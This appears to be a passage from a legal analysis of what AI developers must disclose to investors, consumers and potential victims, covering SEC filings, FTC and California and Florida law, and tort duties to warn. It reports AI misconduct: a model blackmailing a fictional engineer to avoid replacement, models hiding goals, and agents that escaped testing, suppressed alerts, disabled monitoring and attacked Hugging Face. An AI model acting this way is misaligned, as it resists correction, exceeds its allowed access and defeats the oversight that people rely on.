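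Press accounts disagree about how the prospectus described blackmail and resistance to shutdown. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the passage was about advanced future systems and did not say that Claude behaves this way now. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that some models had already shown this behaviour, and Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* also describes it as observed.

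The difference matters because Anthropic had seen the behaviour in its own tests. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. An investor could call the prospectus a half-truth if it mentioned only future models, but the claim would be weak. Anthropic had published the result and newspapers had covered it widely, so repeating it would hardly have altered the total mix of information.

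According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the prospectus warned that automated filters and monitoring systems might be circumvented, outdated or accidentally disabled. The same section described another danger as something that had already happened, saying that a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused Claude in 2025 to attack roughly 30 targets. If the prospectus nowhere mentioned the long lapse in the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the warning about safeguards presented a known failure as a mere possibility. Anthropic's best defence would again be that it had already published the details.

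Anthropic acknowledged the limits of its tests. In the draft quoted by Wang and Soni, it called models' potential awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" and added that some capabilities might not come to light until a released model had caused a serious incident. Diario Popular reports that in the public version, Anthropic also told investors that its most capable models had become better at hiding goals other than the ones they were given. These admissions make it harder for investors to complain later that they took a good test result as proof of safety.

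Anthropic promised little about safety that a court could measure. It told investors that frontier companies must invest in safety and that it believed the market would reward this. But it described the returns on its safety spending as unclear, and the draft gave no figure for that spending. It also warned that employees might become disillusioned if they thought the company was not living up to its values. That warning would be a half-truth if many employees had already told management that the company was not doing so.

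Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had been blunter than the company's prospectus. Before the public filing, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that he had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He had also written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The article warned that if the prospectus were milder, a current employee would be publicly contradicting it.

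Under *Omnicare*, that contradiction carries less legal risk than it might seem to. A company need not adopt its employees' estimates, and Hubinger had said that the risk from current models was low. His seniority makes his view harder to ignore than a junior lawyer's doubts. But according to IBTimes UK, the prospectus acknowledged that people "within our organization" had raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk. If the prospectus did not mention the missing plan, that omission is harder to defend, because it concerns the state of the company's work rather than a guess about the future.

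Some readers still thought that Anthropic had played down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes several passages like this. In one, a failure to keep safety measures in step with new models leads to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business". Securities law encourages this style, since Item 105 covers risks to an investment. Describing a catastrophe mainly as a threat to revenue does not by itself make a prospectus misleading, though it may be strange to read.

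The company also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company could then have to pay victims' claims itself, so harm to the public could also harm shareholders.

### What 1,901 incidents reveal about company filings

Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often harm to other people appears in securities filings. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk. On the samples the researchers checked, the models' classifications closely agreed with a human coder's.

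For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether the company's risk factors had mentioned that type of risk beforehand, and whether the company mentioned the risk in its next report or reported the incident itself.

| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
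| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after they happened. Even this measure was lenient, because it counted general statements as disclosure. In a check of 94 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both before and after, almost half of the matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI, such as a Microsoft warning that algorithms may be flawed. When the researchers counted a warning about any AI harm, about 26% of incidents still remained undisclosed.

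The share of incidents with no matching warning in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seem to have been responding more to ChatGPT's success than to their own failures. The researchers found 972 occasions when a company began to disclose a new type of risk, and only 6% followed a similar incident of its own in the previous year. Companies reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents, and another 23 led to a revision that named the product or harm involved. An investor who sees a new AI warning in an annual report therefore learns little about whether the company has had bad news.

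Companies disclosed the relevant risk in 67% of system failures, where AI made errors, broke down or came under attack, but in only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. In one such incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings had no matching warning.

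Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this gap to the difference between a risk to investors and a risk to other people. An injured driver can sue the carmaker, but members of the public who end up slightly worse informed usually can't sue anybody. In American securities law, the test is financial materiality, meaning whether information matters to the company's investors. Some European rules also require companies to report on impact materiality, meaning their effect on people and the environment. Reporting on both is called double materiality. Under the American test, a result showing that a model endangers strangers matters only if the danger could also hurt the company financially.

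The study can't prove this explanation. The researchers observed disclosures but not costs, so some companies may have left out risks that were financially material. Company size may also explain some of the silence, because a single incident rarely matters to the value of Alphabet or Amazon. The researchers said they did not treat missing warnings as legal violations. They counted harmful events recorded in public databases, so the study doesn't measure how often companies withhold results from their own tests.

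The researchers suggest either adding impact materiality to securities law or giving public authorities more power to fine companies for harming others. The second route looks more likely, because the SEC's task is to protect investors and it has declined to adopt special disclosure rules for AI. Fines would also work through existing securities law, because if a developer faces a large fine for a dangerous model, the test result that reveals the danger becomes more important to its shareholders.

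The study leaves out companies that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, and Anthropic ranked near the top of the excluded companies. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, researchers will be able to use its periodic reports to make the same comparison for a company whose main product is a frontier model.

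## When does a safety claim deceive customers or the public?

Most safety statements that developers publish are voluntary, but once a company makes one, consumer law holds it to a stricter standard than securities fraud law does. An investor who sues for fraud must show that the company meant to deceive or was reckless, while a consumer protection agency usually has to show only that the claim was likely to mislead. An honest mistake can therefore break consumer law.

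### The federal test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) how it decides whether something is deceptive. It must find that:

- a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
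- the statement, omission or practice is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it.

If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. A technical caveat that engineers would understand in a system card may be useless to parents reading an advertisement. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material. It does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

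A test team may know that a monitor has failed while an executive who hasn't been told announces that it works. The executive's ignorance may defeat an investor's fraud claim, as it did in the surgical gown case, but it is no defence to a charge of deception.

The FTC and the courts judge a message by its net impression, so a message can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had mailed cheques, usually for $3.50, to people and small businesses. The small print on the back disclosed that cashing the cheque meant signing up for a monthly internet service, but the Ninth Circuit still found the mailing deceptive. So if a developer advertises its "safest model yet" and describes a serious safeguard failure deep in a long system card, it can't count on the card to correct the advertisement.

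A half-truth can be deceptive, but the FTC does not generally treat a pure omission that way. It made this distinction in *International Harvester* (1984). The company had known for years that hot fuel could spray out of some of its tractors when a farmer loosened the fuel cap. This happened very rarely, but it had burned several people, one of them fatally. Offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for use and free of gross safety hazards, and the FTC thought this hazard was too rare to make that implication false.

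The FTC nevertheless found the company's silence unfair under a separate test. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. A developer that makes no safety claims can therefore still break the law by not disclosing a serious danger to its users.

### Evidence before the claim

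A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on the product, what experts in the field would expect, the cost of getting the evidence and the harm a false claim could do. If a company refers to a particular kind of evidence, as in "independent tests show", it must have that evidence.

The FTC has applied these rules to AI products. In 2024 it sued Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools, for claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons. A scanner at one school had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used to stab another student. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, because Workado had developed it with academic writing. Both companies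 settled.

A developer could easily repeat Workado's mistake with safety tests. Its filter might block 98% of the dangerous requests in one collection of prompts. If the developer advertises that the filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests, it is making a claim about all the dangerous requests that real users will write, and it has no evidence for that. It could safely give the figure if it also described the collection.

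A true claim can also become misleading after it is published. Suppose a developer's website correctly states that nobody has found a general way around its biological safeguards, and a hired tester then finds one. The statement was lawful when the developer published it, but leaving it online would now mislead new customers. Consumer law requires the developer to remove or correct the claim, but not to announce the tester's result.

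The FTC has weak penalties for a first offence. It can usually obtain an order against the company but not a fine, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main route for recovering consumers' money in court. A company that breaks an FTC order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Private parties can't sue under the FTC Act. For a developer that has never been under an FTC order, state law is often the more immediate threat.

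### How California and Florida differ

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices, along with misleading advertising. "Fraudulent" is unusually broad here, because the state only needs to show that members of the public are likely to be deceived and does not have to prove intent. Because the law also bans "unlawful" practices, the state can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition.

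Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act follows federal law more closely and requires courts to give great weight to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret the federal ban. A breach of another law violates the Act only if that law itself forbids unfair or deceptive conduct. The Act applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines in terms of advertising, offering or supplying goods and services. A statement about how a company tests unreleased models fits that definition less easily than it fits California's "business practice".

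| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Banned conduct | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices; misleading advertising | Unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices in trade or commerce |
| Breaches of other laws that count | Almost any | Only of laws against unfair or deceptive conduct |
| Usual maximum penalty per violation | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Knowledge needed for the penalty | None | The company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive |
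| Damages for consumers' losses | No, but courts can order money returned | Yes |

California's lower maximum penalty can still produce the larger total, because courts may count each copy of a misleading document as a violation. Johnson & Johnson sold pelvic mesh implants with instructions and marketing material that left out or played down serious complications it knew about. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and the state's advertising law, at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum. The case is also a warning to AI developers, because the company was penalized for publishing safety information that omitted known bad results.

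### SB 53's rule on false statements

SB 53 has its own ban on misleading statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its safety framework.

Neither part applies to a developer's statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive says the safeguards are working and sincerely believes it, but has never asked anyone, the statement is made in good faith but may still be unreasonable.

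Anthropic's "very low" risk rating of February 2026 tests the exception, because Anthropic issued it while its biological filters were off for contractors. Nothing suggests that the people who wrote the rating knew about the filters, so they probably acted in good faith. Whether the rating was reasonable depends on whether Anthropic should have checked that the filters were running, a question an investor could also raise. A regulator would also have to show that the error was material, and Anthropic's later review found no clear misuse.

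Under the exception, a claim is judged as of the time the developer made it, so a later discovery does not turn a reasonable claim into an offence. Repeating the claim after the discovery would be much harder to defend.

The exception probably doesn't protect a developer from other laws either. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has permitted, but it distinguished permitting conduct from merely not prohibiting it. SB 53 only exempts good-faith, reasonable statements from its own ban, so it probably creates no safe harbour against a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. A developer that makes an honest and reasonable mistake about catastrophic risk could therefore be liable under that law even though it hasn't violated SB 53's ban.

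### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state's allegations are in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. No court has ruled on any of them (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

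California alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how safely it develops its models. The table below lists the main allegations, including some taken from reports on the complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

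| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | Facts the state sets against it |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems |
| It monitored its models robustly | It did not run the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework called for; in October it reported that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
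| It tested models in secure environments that they could not break out of | Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days; agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately removed or left out its public products' safeguards during training and experiments, and continued testing despite evidence that its containment was too weak |

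OpenAI conceded some of these facts in August, when it admitted that it had not been running its existing monitors on the hacking tests and that early signals should have triggered a response. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's researchers had considered the missing monitoring important. The harder dispute will probably be over what OpenAI had promised.

The state is imprecise when it says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Hugging Face did announce the attack first, but OpenAI says its own investigators connected the attack to OpenAI's agents and then told Hugging Face. The difference matters little to whether OpenAI deceived anyone, because in both versions OpenAI found out days late.

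The exact wording of OpenAI's promises, which the complaint's introduction paraphrases, matters more, because a company can escape liability for puffery, meaning praise or aspiration so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute between grass-seed companies, the Ninth Circuit treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but not the claim of "50% Less Mowing", because it was specific and measurable.

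A promise of "appropriate" safeguards is close to the slogan. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes two of OpenAI's leaders as saying that the company's "first commitment" is to build AI in service of humanity, which is also close to the slogan. "Constant oversight" is much closer to the mowing claim, because a court can check whether anybody or anything was watching. If OpenAI used those words or close equivalents about all its testing, the state has a strong argument that they were false. The argument is weaker if OpenAI described only its usual practice or the safeguards on its commercial products.

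The last row of the table is the weakest on its own. Developers sometimes need to remove safeguards to measure everything a model can do, and OpenAI had said publicly that some of its published test results came from models without the usual commercial safeguards. The state needs to show that OpenAI led people to believe it did something else, or that it removed the safeguards without adequate containment.

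### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI allegedly told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, California says this is more than OpenAI has publicly disclosed or outside researchers have found. The figure is OpenAI's own count, and IBTimes UK notes that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the losses of control may have been minor.

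OpenAI published six cases of misalignment in September and warned readers not to use them to estimate how often its models misbehave. That warning helps OpenAI answer a charge that it told a half-truth, because a reader who heeded it would not have assumed that there were only six. The warning would help less if OpenAI already knew of dozens of others and let readers think the six were most of what it had found. Whether OpenAI knew of them by then depends on when it counted them.

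The state also alleges that OpenAI blocked its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Refusing to answer a regulator's questions could undermine OpenAI's claim to have been transparent, though the refusal is not itself a misleading statement to customers.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit, which the company gave to CNBC. OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. It said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it would continue to work with the Attorney General's office.

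This reply does not address whether OpenAI's earlier statements were accurate. Other companies' failures are no defence to a charge of deception, and later openness can't correct what customers had already read. Both points could still influence a judge setting a penalty or deciding whether an order is necessary.

OpenAI's disclosures have also supplied some of the evidence against it. The state cites the October report about disabled monitoring and OpenAI research from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers may respond by publishing less, but that may only delay discovery, since the state learned of the 80 cases through its own inquiries. The later reports don't show that OpenAI's earlier statements were false when it made them, but they could be evidence against the same claims if OpenAI kept making them afterwards.

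### What the state wants

California makes two claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, covers both the allegedly misleading statements and the agents' access to other people's systems. The second is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the conduct, remove the danger, return money it obtained unfairly and give up any resulting profits. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

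The state also wants each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation by both defendants, each would owe $200,000. If it counted each person who received a misleading statement, as in the Johnson & Johnson case, 100,000 recipients could mean $250 million per defendant. The state would have to prove that each defendant was responsible and how many people the statements reached.

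### Why the case may not test SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. California seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation, not the penalty of up to $1 million that SB 53 allows. It could still use a breach of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

The allegation that OpenAI failed to run the monitoring in its framework seems to fit SB 53 well. If OpenAI had publicly claimed to be following the framework, the state could have relied directly on SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance. SB 53 also penalises a large developer for breaking its framework, regardless of what it has said about compliance.

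The older law has several advantages for the state. It doesn't require the misleading statement to concern catastrophic risk or the framework. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that a break-in that killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion was not a catastrophic risk, and that its assurances about test environments were about ordinary security. The older law also has no exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. And it reaches back four years, so the state can use assurances that OpenAI gave before SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

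Basing the case on a general ban on deceptive business practices also protects it from the dispute over preemption. The federal proposals mainly target state laws written for AI, and a general ban is much harder to describe as an AI regulation.

If the case continues on its current legal basis, the court may never have to decide what SB 53 means by "materially" misleading, or how much checking makes a statement "reasonable". Developers would still lack guidance on both. But a ruling for California would show that SB 53 isn't the only law governing what developers say about severe risks.

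### Florida, eight more states and the FTC

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns ChatGPT as a consumer product rather than tests of unreleased models, and it rests entirely on Florida law. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters and addicted children. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the company also disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside it.

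Some of the disputed claims are more specific than others. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes an advertisement assuring parents that ChatGPT has "always-on teen safety protections", which Florida can test against how the product works. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is vaguer. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket is in between, since buyers expect exaggeration in slogans but may take this one as a claim about accuracy.

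Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable is mixed. Florida cites a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers. That figure combines several products and covers only questions about the news, so it is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT helps to run a farm, the subject of one advertisement. Florida also objects that the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI can point to the notice about mistakes in the ChatGPT window, but under the net-impression rule, a warning that customers see only after signing up may come too late.

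Florida's Act excludes claims for personal injury and death. The state can use the Act to argue that safety claims misled buyers, but must rely on other law to recover for the injuries.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. The suits allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model. These suits are closer to traditional consumer cases than California's is, because the people allegedly harmed were users of the product.

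Nonprofits are trying the same California law against the wider industry. On November 12, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it let a doctors' association count staff time it had diverted to fighting an insurer's policy. The nonprofits may be able to use that ruling, but they would still have to connect their costs to particular conduct by each company.

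The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations but has not sued either company over safety incidents. The investigation began in the summer, and in October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

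The FTC is investigating under its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices, so it evidently thinks those powers may cover safety incidents at AI companies. It will probably compare internal records with what the companies told customers. An investigation does not mean that anybody broke the law.

### Are public safety statements sales claims?

OpenAI could object that consumer law doesn't apply to most of what it said about testing. People subscribe to ChatGPT to write emails or code. A blog post about how the company contains experimental models is addressed to researchers, governments and the public, and few subscribers will have read it. OpenAI could therefore argue that the post contributes to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising, and that subscribers would have bought the same product whatever the post said.

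Companies raised similar doubts about privacy policies. Few customers read these long documents either, and most companies had no general federal duty to publish one. But the FTC treats the promises in them as claims about the product. In 2002 it charged Microsoft with exaggerating the security of Passport, its online login service, although the FTC had found no breach. It also brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow agreements on moving personal data from Europe to the United States. These agreements were voluntary, but the FTC could check whether a company that claimed to comply with them did so.

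The closest precedent is the FTC's 2017 case against Uber. After news reports that Uber employees were spying on passengers' journeys, the company announced that it was closely monitoring staff access to customers' data. The FTC alleged that Uber had built an automated monitoring system, stopped using it in less than a year, and then rarely checked on employees for more than nine months. Uber had made the announcement to calm a public controversy, but the FTC still treated it as a claim to consumers, and Uber settled. The allegation that Uber claimed continuous monitoring when it had largely stopped is very similar to what California alleges against OpenAI.

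These cases have two weaknesses as precedents. Most ended in settlements, so courts seldom tested the FTC's reasoning. They also concerned customers' own data, which customers have an obvious reason to care about, whereas OpenAI's agents mainly endangered other organisations. A subscriber might disapprove of that without seeing it as a reason to buy a different chatbot.

*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) helps to close that gap in California. Critics had accused Nike of mistreating workers in its Asian factories, and the company defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that Nike's statements were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. The California Supreme Court held, four to three, that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was making factual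 claims about its own operations to keep its customers. Some buyers cared how Nike treated its workers, even though it made no difference to the quality of the shoes.

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it without deciding the case, and the parties settled. The California Supreme Court's ruling still binds the state's trial courts, including the one hearing the case against OpenAI. The ruling doesn't cover everything a developer says. For example, an essay on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity is part of a public debate, even if the author runs an AI company. But "We monitor our agents at all times" is a factual claim about the company's own operations, and businesses that plan to give those agents access to their computer systems have reason to rely on it.

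OpenAI's best remaining argument would be that particular statements never reached customers or would not have affected their decisions. That could reduce the number of violations, or defeat the deception claim if it applies to every statement. It would not defeat the nuisance claim, which depends on how OpenAI ran its tests and on the danger to other people.

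## When must a developer warn the people its model could harm?

The duty to warn comes from tort law. It covers dangers that a developer knows or should know about, and it is clearest when the developer can identify the people in danger and they could protect themselves if warned. Many bad test results don't meet both of these last two conditions.

### What "knew or should have known" means

A victim can sue over a missing warning in two ways. One is a negligence claim, in which the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never bought anything from it.

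Product liability, which applies to companies that make or sell products, can be stricter. In California, a maker must warn of dangers that were known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available, when it distributed the product. It can't argue in its defense that silence was reasonable. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, use this standard. They allege that OpenAI failed to warn users of "known or knowable" dangers of dependency, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

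Under either kind of claim, a company cannot excuse a failure to warn by saying it didn't know of a danger it could easily have discovered. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker's suit against asbestos makers, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to keep up with research and test their products as thoroughly as the danger warranted. An AI developer would probably have to follow published research and users' complaints, and run the tests that its competitors commonly run.

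### What makes a warning adequate

An adequate warning reaches the people who need it and describes the harm, how serious it is, and how to avoid it. In *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), the booklet for a contraceptive pill warned of blood clots that could be fatal but did not mention strokes. A woman who had a stroke sued, and the highest court in Massachusetts held that a jury could find the warning inadequate. By that standard, a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not warn users that the chatbot may encourage suicide. A system card may be specific enough, but few ordinary users will see it.

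A developer that sells other businesses access to its model can sometimes rely on them to pass a warning on to their users. Courts consider how serious the danger is, how likely the business is to tell its users, and how easily the developer could reach those users itself.

The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida said that a claim fails if the person never read the warning or already knew the danger. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. At that stage, it was enough for her to allege that she would have kept him off the app had she known the danger. She did not have to show that she usually followed warnings.

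### Dangers discovered after release

A company may have to warn people about a danger it discovers after selling a product. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), General Motors learned that some new Buicks had defective brakes. It told its dealers but not the owners. A garage worker forgot that one car's brakes had failed and drove it into a mechanic. The Michigan Supreme Court held that General Motors should have warned owners promptly.

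States differ on how far this duty goes, and Illinois generally imposes none for defects that a maker first discovers after the sale. The American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of tort law, would require a warning after a sale if:

- the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know of the risk;
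- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning;
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can meet these conditions more easily than a carmaker, because it can show every user a message at their next login. It also supplies the model again with each new conversation, so a court might apply the ordinary duty to warn instead. A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download may not know who has them, so a public notice may be the best it can do.

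### When the duty reaches people who are not customers

A manufacturer can be liable to people who did not buy its product, such as the injured mechanic in *Comstock*. Florida also extends strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders, as the court in *Garcia* noted. Holding a company responsible is harder when one of its users deliberately attacks somebody else, because the law generally imposes no duty to control other people or to warn their potential victims.

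*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) made an exception. A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that if therapists know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 that permit it. She argues for a narrow version of this duty for AI companies, covering conversations that their automated systems have already flagged.

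Her proposal is more practical in one respect than one based on test results, because a flagged conversation may identify both the dangerous person and the victim. But an AI company has millions of users and lacks a therapist's training in judging who is dangerous. Many people write violent things that they will never act on, so a broad duty to warn would produce many false alarms and encourage surveillance.

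### Is a chatbot a product?

Victims can use the stricter product rules only if the chatbot is a product, but they can sue in negligence either way. In *Garcia*, the court treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The court also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected.

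The ruling left the question open. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. A trial court's order also doesn't bind other courts.

California's courts may have more influence. In February 2026 they coordinated twelve suits over ChatGPT in San Francisco. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". The courts had not yet decided whether it is a product or a service when National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) described the litigation in May.

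In a related case that has gone further, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed a young user. The judge upheld the verdict on June 9, distinguishing the platforms' design from the content on them, as Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports. Meta expects to win on appeal. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that courts are still deciding whether such features count as products. The distinction between design and content will be harder to apply to chatbots than to Instagram, where users write the posts, because a chatbot's developer designs the system that produces its words.

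### Claims that the developer knew and shipped anyway

Internal findings have already helped one plaintiff. Garcia alleged that Google had refused in 2021 to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, and that its employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a model's words. Two of LaMDA's developers later founded Character Technologies. The court in *Garcia* held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew the start-up was distributing a defective product. Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up required actual knowledge.

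Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that the court could not consider what Google did to correct the problem after 2021. The criticism is fair, since concerns about one model prove little about a later product. But the case also shows how little evidence a plaintiff may need to get past the first stage of a lawsuit. A documented test failure in the model that caused the harm would be much stronger evidence.

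The plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases also allege that OpenAI rushed the product to market without adequate safety testing, according to National Law Review. A developer can therefore face a claim for ignoring its test results or for testing too little.

### Safeguards that fail with distressed users

If a test shows that a chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations with distressed people, the developer should warn users, businesses that offer the model and, where children use it, parents. The warning should appear in the conversation, explain that the chatbot may become less safe as the conversation continues and may encourage self-harm, and include a way to reach human help. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but it did so in a blog post that many at-risk users would never have read.

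Even a prominent warning may not be enough, because someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to act on it. A warning also doesn't generally excuse a company from adopting a reasonable, safer design. Reliably interrupting conversations with users in crisis would protect more people than a warning would.

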